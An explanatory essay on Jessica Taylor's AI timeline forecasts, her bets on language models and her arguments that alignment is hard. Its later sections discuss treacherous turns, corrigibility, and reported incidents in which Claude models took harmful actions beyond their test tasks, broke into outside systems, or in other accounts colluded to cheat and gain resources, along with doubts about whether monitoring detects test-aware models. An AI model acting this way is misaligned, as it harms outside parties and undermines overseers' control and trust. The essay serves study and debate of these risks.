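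There was also evidence of pressure to predict long timelines. One commenter listed well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who had said AGI was far away. Many in the field remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, and considered long timelines more respectable. Others replied that nonprofits and academics have their own reasons to exaggerate, since a very dangerous technology creates demand for experts who can explain the dangers.

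Taylor accepted that there was reason to expect some distortion in favour of mainstream views and admitted being unable to prove that the case for it was weaker, but doubted being able to write an equally persuasive essay about it without lying. The essay should not be dismissed just because someone could also argue for a bias the other way, since some arguments are stronger than others. But it presented only one side, so Alexander was right that it could not establish which way the overall bias went.

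Secrecy makes the debate over timelines harder to settle. Taylor said that if the technical arguments for AGI coming soon had seemed sound, the essay would have been very different or would not have been written. A commenter compared this to someone publishing an article that argues biological weapons are too difficult to make to be worth worrying about. A reader who knows an easy way to make one won't reply with instructions. Similarly, the commenter argued, people who think they know how to build AGI may stay silent while skeptics publish freely, which would make the public case for short timelines look weaker than it is.

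Outsiders still can't tell whether a secret contains anything dangerous. Another commenter recalled that the United States had justified the Space Shuttle by savings that didn't add up. Soviet officials assumed that the Americans must have a secret use for it and developed a copy, but there was none. One suggestion was for forecasters to publish their probabilities and say roughly how much of their reasoning was private. This would reveal little and at least let others check their record later. It would also have answered much of Taylor's complaint about MIRI.

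### The Median Group's models

Taylor had already worked on numerical forecasts. In 2018 Taylor and five others founded the Median Group, a small research organisation in Berkeley. It produced an interactive model of AI timelines that year and an improved version in 2019.

The model treats progress in AI as an accumulation of insights, meaning advances in understanding that let a system do more with the same resources. The group assumed that extra computing power could not replace insights. It listed discoveries since 1945 that seemed at least as important as the LSTM, a type of neural network from the 1990s that can carry information across a long sequence. New insights had arrived at a roughly constant rate, which the model extends into the future. The remaining unknown is how many insights AGI needs in total.

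Users could enter their own guess or choose a Pareto distribution, which allows for the possibility that the total number of insights needed is very large. If researchers have found n insights so far, the probability that AGI needs more than x is (n/x)^a, where a smaller value of a makes large totals more likely. If a = 0.25, the probability that twice the present number will be enough is 1 − (1/2)^0.25, or about 16 percent. The first n insights took about 75 years, so at the same rate the next n would take until the 2090s. For an even chance of AGI, researchers would need 16 times the present number, which would take more than a thousand years at that rate.

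Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave similar figures for the insight-based model in a review of timeline forecasts. The review also covered a model based on how long researchers have tried and failed to build AGI, and Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which compares the computation needed to train an AI with the computation in brains and in evolution. Epoch interpolated some of the numbers.

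| Model | AGI or transformative AI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Year with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insight-based | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 |
| Length of past failure | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 |
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 |

Epoch AI's staff weighted five models for forecasting AI timelines by how much they trusted each, giving the insight-based model 3 percent and biological anchors 50 percent. They thought that assuming a constant rate of discovery might be too optimistic if researchers had already found the easy insights, or too pessimistic if more investment would speed up the search. The second possibility has become more important as investment in AI has grown sharply.

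For its other model, also from this period, the group examined a proposal for reaching AGI soon through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The group found the proposal surprising, very roughly estimated what it would take, and concluded that it was not a credible route in the near term. The result depends partly on how much harder real life is than Go, which nobody knows how to estimate. When asked about timelines years later, Taylor still pointed people to both models.

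### Taylor's bets on language models

Taylor began a yearly review of other people's forecasts with *2023 in AI predictions*. A commenter objected that the list contained mostly short timelines, much the same complaint that Alexander had made in 2019. Taylor said that long timelines seemed like the default, so specific predictions of AGI soon stood out more. This time Taylor acted on the complaint and added several long forecasts that people suggested.

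The list included one of Taylor's own forecasts. Taylor expected that by July 2025 AI might be able to write a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. But Taylor thought AI would probably still fail by then at a similar task that people find easy.

Taylor then had a long exchange with someone who was apparently Paul Christiano, since he called his earlier self "2018 Paul". He gave the task to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It first used letters instead of words, then produced only 18 words, and got the answer right after another hint. On a second attempt, it filled the gaps with placeholders such as "unique8" and failed to identify why he was dissatisfied. He thought better training would fix this, and gave even odds that by the end of 2024 Taylor would be unable to spend an hour designing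 a puzzle that was easy for people and hard for the best public AI agent.

They also discussed filling small grids with letters. In one puzzle, one row and one column of a four-by-four grid must each contain only a single letter, a second column must contain some letter three times, and no other row or column may repeat a letter. (AAAA, ABCD, ABDC, ABEF is a solution.) The other party gave AI a 70 percent chance of solving this puzzle by the end of 2024. Taylor prepared seven unpublished puzzles of similar difficulty to one already posted and predicted that the best language model would probably not solve four of the eight by then. Keeping the seven private stopped developers from training on them, but it also meant only Taylor could score the forecast.

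Taylor said in advance that losing would perhaps mean AI was advancing 1.6 times as fast in the short term as expected. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had surprised Taylor, and GPT-4 much less so. Even so, Taylor's long-term AGI timelines had hardly changed, because Taylor thought AGI would need many technologies besides language models. This view is consistent, but it makes the long-term forecast hard to test, because someone who holds it can lose one bet after another about language models and barely change the expected date of AGI.

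When asked to name something that AI would not do for a long time, Taylor chose finishing *Ocarina of Time*, a 1998 adventure game in the *Zelda* series. The AI could practise on other games, but it could have no more than 100 hours on *Zelda* games, no guides, no serious exploitation of bugs and no help from people who knew the game. Taylor thought AI would probably not manage this by 2033, because it requires planning and puzzle-solving in an unfamiliar world. The other party expected it sooner, and guessed that a serious engineering effort would have a 25 percent chance of success within two years. He also pointed out that few developers would make the effort. They would probably have to train a new model on data with every mention of *Zelda* removed, for no obvious commercial gain. If no AI has succeeded by the end of 2033, the reason could as easily be developers' lack of interest as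 AI's lack of ability.

### The 2025 review and the results of 2026

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked the word-sequence forecast false and wrote, "I underestimated LLM progress, especially from reasoning models." (LLMs are large language models, and reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.) The error concerned the ability that Taylor had doubted in 2019.

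Nine of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Taylor assessed in the review erred in the opposite direction, by overestimating AI. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Another forecaster expected AI to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. A third predicted a score of 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, but the best result was 37.2 percent. The only prediction that Taylor marked simply correct was Marcus's, that no single system would be able to do more than four of a list of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

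This supports the essay's claim that public forecasts about AI tend to be too optimistic. However, Taylor called the list a convenience sample and noted that people who make striking near-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress. Some of the verdicts are debatable. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. Taylor marked this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that counting lines of code isn't a useful measure.

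The verdicts don't show how far wrong a forecast was, which matters greatly in one case. In 2024 someone gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Taylor correctly marked the forecast false. On 8 September 2026, a little over eight months after the deadline, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?".

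In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain proof-checking software, certified it as correct ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). The forecast had looked like hype at the end of 2025, but it was wrong by less than a year.

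These results are hard to reconcile with the technical view that the 2019 essay relied on. Systems built on deep learning can now reason well enough to prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for generations. The results also count against the Median Group's assumption about computing power. A company with enough computers can run ten thousand agents for 88 hours, which amounts to about a century of work by a single agent. A defender of the Median Group's model could fairly reply that reasoning models were themselves a new insight, but that insight seems to have brought far more progress than one small step on a path that might take a thousand years.

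The boldest forecasts about work have missed by more than those about mathematics. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought that world-class AI mathematicians would probably appear within a year, and he was largely right. Another forecaster on Taylor's list saw "zero chance" that AI would not be able to do all jobs by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, AI is nowhere near that. Computers can check proofs, which makes it easier for developers to train AI to write them, but most jobs have no similar test. Taylor now considers "AGI" an increasingly unhelpful term and prefers predictions about specific abilities.

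A commenter on the 2019 essay returned to it six years later and admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact. They thought the "boosters" had often argued badly but were right that most people underrated AI.

The executives in the survey still have until 2029 for their singularity, and the unnamed organisation has until 2039 for AGI.

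## Taylor's 2023 case that alignment is difficult

In December 2023 Taylor published an essay on why alignment is difficult. She had learned the argument mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, and partly from Paul Christiano, but put it in her own terms. She thought a clear account of the difficulty would be useful even if alignment turned out to be easy, because researchers could look for AI designs that avoid the worst difficulties. The essay took no position on when AGI would arrive. One reader doubted that Taylor understood Yudkowsky's views as well as she claimed and offered to bet on it, but wouldn't say what she had got wrong.

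### What it means to share human values

Taylor assumed that the human brain contains one or more approximate utility maximizers, parts that in effect score possible outcomes and steer a person towards those that score higher. She also assumed that evolution strongly influenced those scores. She adopted both assumptions without arguing for them, to work out one version of the problem in detail.

Taylor used "human values" to mean these scores. They can differ from what people say they value, since people often profess whatever their society expects. She then defined the alignment of an AI's goal as V(w*), where w* is the best possible world according to that goal and V(w) is how good a world w is by human values. If evolution shaped V, there is no reason to expect an AI with a different origin to arrive at the same values just by growing smarter. Taylor expected other intelligent animals,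 including aliens, to have values closer to human values than an AI would by default.

Taylor disagreed with Yudkowsky about how closely an AI's values must match ours. He holds that value is fragile, so an AI with all but one of our values might still create a nearly worthless future. For example, an AI without boredom might repeat a single excellent experience forever. Taylor thought this was a poor example because boredom serves other values by pushing people to explore and find useful things to do. She also suspected that human values overlap, so losing one would do limited damage, much as a trained neural network still works after losing a few neurons. A commenter replied that a very capable AI would learn better ways to explore and could then do without boredom.

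### How a problem-solver could acquire its own goals

Taylor was fairly confident that consequentialist reasoning is useful for solving hard problems. Fixing a sink takes planning, unlike multiplying large numbers, because success depends on whether the sink works afterwards. Even a mathematician trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem has to judge which thoughts are likely to help. Developers who keep looking for better problem-solvers should therefore eventually find systems that plan.

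She was less sure that such a planner would model the real world, but thought it might, because working out where its problems come from would often help it solve them. The best description of a photograph, for instance, depends on how people describe things. The planner also has limited capacity, which it can use more efficiently if it knows what people are likely to ask. It has less reason to learn this for arithmetic, since one short procedure handles every sum.

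Taylor called the next step, from modelling the world to caring about it, speculative. An AI cares about the world in this sense if it chooses actions for their effects on the world beyond the problem it was given. Taylor drew a comparison with animals bred to solve puzzles, which would still want other things, but admitted that this is a poor analogy for most machine learning, which adjusts a system directly for its performance on the task. Still, a broad goal may be simpler than a narrow one, and training may find it first. For example, an AI mathematician might end up pursuing elegance, or power over its surroundings, outside mathematics as well as in it.

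One commenter objected that a system which only weighs explanations of its data has no reason to prefer one state of the world to another. Taylor mostly accepted this where the data are fixed, but argued that if developers reward a system for understanding the world better, it may learn to run experiments, which change the world.

These two uncertain steps matter most for an AI that works only on abstract problems. People also want AI to act in the world, and some of that work, such as exploring space, requires long-range planning. Taylor gives the example of a paperclip factory whose AI is so good at maximizing output that it destroys the environment people live in. The danger grows if machines can mine metal, refine silicon and make their own chips, because they would then no longer need people.

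Testing an AI before release would not reliably reveal its goals. Taylor had pointed out in 2017 that systems with very different goals can behave alike in training, so she considered good short-term behaviour weak evidence of an AI's values. Researchers call it a treacherous turn when a system complies until it is strong enough to win, then stops complying.

Taylor also argued that rules offer little protection, because general agents tend to get around constraints. People, for example, gain influence over their employers and overthrow their governments. She thought this often turns out tolerably because the people doing it have human values. An obedient AI behaves much like an obedient employee, but the difference between their values matters most once they stop obeying.

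### Ontology identification and indexical values

Giving an AI human values as its goal would solve all this, but Taylor saw two theoretical obstacles. One is ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that a mind takes the world to be made of. People's values concern things like friendship, and a very advanced AI might model the world with better concepts that don't include such things. Its designers would have to find whatever in the AI's model corresponds to friendship. Taylor compared this change in concepts to the shift from alchemy to chemistry, but expected it to be larger. A modern chemist who inherited an alchemist's ambition to perfect base metals would struggle to say what counts as success.

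The other obstacle is that many values are indexical, meaning they refer to the person who holds them. Alice wants food in her own stomach. If Bob copied her goal, he would want food in his. To serve Alice, he has to translate it into a goal of getting food to her, and the translation is much harder when the goal is something like satisfying her taste in art. Physicists have exact rules for converting one observer's measurements of position and speed into another's. Taylor thought alignment would need a similar "semantic theory of relativity" for goals, and nobody had worked one out.

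Several commenters answered that language models had already overcome both obstacles. They said GPT-4 had learned human concepts well from an enormous amount of writing and could handle Alice and Bob wanting different dinners. Taylor replied that an AI can know what people want without making it a goal. One commenter then proposed training a system to predict a large set of human judgements. Taylor objected that this would teach the system what people say about their values. Nobody can check an AI's estimate of what a person wants deep down the way they can check whether a robot washed the dishes without breaking them.

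That objection depends on evolution having fixed much of what people want. The same commenter pointed out that humans have produced both the Jains, who try to harm no living thing, and Genghis Khan's Mongols. If culture shapes values that strongly, human writing contains far more information about what people value than Taylor allowed. She accepted that language models rely heavily on human concepts, and her worry about ontology mainly concerned later systems that develop their own.

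### Instructions as an easier target

Another commenter thought most of these difficulties were irrelevant because no sensible developer would try to give the first AGI a complete set of human values. It would be much easier to build an AGI that does what its developers mean and asks them when it is unsure or the stakes are high. The developers could correct misunderstandings as they arose and leave the question of what humanity values for later.

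Taylor had considered something close to this in the essay. An AI might be safe without sharing human values if it let people correct it or shut it down (corrigibility) and avoided large side effects. She thought both properties were hard to specify and that researchers had made little progress on corrigibility. Both would probably also make the AI less effective. For example, a paperclip factory that protects its surroundings has to leave some resources in the ground, while a less careful competitor may not, although laws prevent some of the damage.

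The commenter's proposal answers the two theoretical obstacles well, since an AI that can ask Alice what she wants for dinner doesn't need a general theory of how to translate her goals. But developers would still have to test whether an AI aims to follow instructions or is only following them for now, and the commenter agreed that the technical work would remain difficult.

### Minds close to the human one

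Taylor herself preferred approaches that improve on human minds. People might use genetic enhancement or, much harder, brain emulation, running a detailed copy of a person's brain on a computer. With a better understanding of psychology and neuroscience, they might also build simulated people who are much more capable but have very similar values.

She reasoned that in minds similar to ours, capability and alignment go together. Human values helped our ancestors survive, so losing one of them usually makes a person less capable. People with pain asymbolia, for example, feel pain but don't mind it, which makes it harder for them to protect themselves. Highly capable minds with nothing like our values are possible, but their design is so different from ours that small improvements to a human mind are unlikely to produce one. Enhanced people would also already want their own dinners and friendships,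 so nobody would have to translate those goals. Taylor expected enhancement to change people's values somewhat and thought the gain in ability could easily be worth it.

The main difficulty is that a small change in values may matter a great deal once someone has enough power. A commenter discussing human-like AI observed that autocrats have nearly always used unchecked power to benefit themselves, their families and their friends, and could think of only one exception. The same would apply to a greatly enhanced human. Taylor's argument gives a reason to prefer such a person to an AI with alien goals, which is a low standard.

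Wei Dai suggested another approach, using AI assistants that are good at philosophy to help solve the problems of ontology and indexical values. He saw a substantial chance, above 10 percent, that AI assistants would be good at philosophy by default, but thought it risky to depend on that. Taylor expected AI tools to help in much the same way as human enhancement. She added that it would be wise to find out first what philosophers are actually doing, since some of their work is better explained by the need for funding and allies.

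### The Obliqueness Thesis

In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Taylor questioned the assumption she had started from, that values are a distinct part of a mind. She criticized the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom states as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky also describes a strong version, which holds that giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. Taylor rejected both this strong version and the opposite view, that all goals converge as intelligence increases. She argued that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading every agent to the same ones.

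One of Taylor's arguments is that an agent's behaviour isn't enough to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is 20 percent, and that carrying an umbrella gains her 8 points if it rains and loses her 1 point if it doesn't. She takes it, because her expected gain of 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 is more than her expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Ben thinks the chance of rain is one in three, but he minds getting wet half as much, so the umbrella gains him only 4 points if it rains. His expected gain is 1/3 × 4 = 1.33 and his expected loss is 2/3 × 1 = 0.67, so the ratio is still two to one and he takes an umbrella too. In general, an agent's choices stay the same if it doubles the odds it gives an event and halves everything it stands to gain or lose if the event happens. Since beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, Taylor doubted that anyone could separate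 out values that stay fixed. She considered this one of her weaker arguments, because some beliefs may stay fixed too.

Taylor based her model of what happens instead on logical induction, a method she had helped develop at MIRI for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Two versions of the method can settle on different probabilities for statements that can't be proved or disproved, but each version keeps revising those probabilities to fit its other beliefs. Taylor thought an advanced agent's values might change in the same way.

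Better concepts also change values. A goal about paperclips makes most sense to a mind at about the human level, and is less natural to one that sees the world in terms of deeper physics. In 2023 Taylor called ontology identification hard. She later doubted that it had a satisfactory solution, and suggested that human values might not exist as a fixed thing that an AI could adopt. This makes it less clear what an aligned AI would be aligned with. It also adds to the doubts about human enhancement, because people who became much more intelligent would probably want different things.

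Dai replied that alignment was as important as ever if advanced AIs would end up with different values, only some of them acceptable to us. Yudkowsky had long proposed aiming at what people would want if they knew more and thought longer, which already allows for some change in values. Dai is right that partial convergence offers little reassurance. Taylor roughly guessed that values come within three degrees of depending entirely on intelligence, though she admitted she didn't know what the number measured.

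Another post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), accepts Taylor's point and goes further. It grants that an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips fairly illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values. But it rejects as unproven the idea, which people also use the example to suggest, that such a stupid goal would survive unlimited reflection. Even if this criticism is correct, an AI could replace the paperclip goal with a more sophisticated one that is just as bad for people.

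### Myopia and the AI agents of 2026

Despite these difficulties, Taylor was "not very worried" in 2023 about the machine learning of the time. One of her main reasons was that it produces myopic agents, which optimise only for short-term results. Suppose a language model made a slightly worse prediction of the next word in order to steer the text towards something easier to predict later. Training would penalise the worse prediction without rewarding it for making later ones easier, so the behaviour would tend to disappear. Taylor thought such systems were more like tools than agents.

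This also weakened a premise of the argument Taylor had reconstructed in 2017, that opaque reasoning comes with an effectively random goal. She now pointed out that gradient descent pushes a system's inner workings towards the task, so it doesn't pick at random among systems that perform well. In the comments she said language models didn't pose much of an alignment problem, since they roughly imitate human agency and Christiano's methods would basically work on them. A commenter answered that models that imitate people will also pick up deceit and greed.

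Taylor's reassurance covered text prediction and reinforcement learning on fairly short tasks in settings that are easy to simulate. Developers have since trained agents with reinforcement learning that can reward the result of a long series of steps, so a step that looks bad by itself gets credit if it helps finish the job. The *June 2026 progress report* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes agents that can recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, work that would take people weeks. An agent that plans over weeks of work is no longer myopic in the way that a text predictor is, though long tasks don't prove that it has long-term goals, since its goals may end with the task.

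Agents have also done real harm in pursuit of short-term goals. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

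Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. These are easier to excuse, because the models had been instructed that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and a set-up mistake had connected them to it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious, although Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged by the first scan.

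In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. One would expect the second fault in a capable but short-sighted agent. So Taylor may have been right that current training doesn't produce secret long-term plans, but it doesn't follow that the systems are safe tools. Her example of the paperclip factory fits these incidents better than her argument from myopia does. The models pursued the task they had been given but didn't stop to check before doing something drastic, which an AI that follows instructions still needs to do.

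Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, describe worse behaviour, including groups of agents that worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. The three writers have campaigned for years against building such systems and choose dramatic language, but MIRI did predict in its early papers that agents would gather resources. Cheating on a task could still be short-sighted, since it may earn the agent its reward.

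Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, held a view close to Taylor's before these incidents. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. It is hard to know when models stop being well aligned. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on the tests. This is Taylor's point about short-term compliance. Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning after the incidents. Taylor's argument covers this part of training least well.

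Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed. In a short review of that argument published by METR in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though they say it didn't change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

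Taylor and METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, both judged the AI of their time to be fairly safe. Taylor relied on how developers train these systems, while the reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, which are growing quickly, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training.
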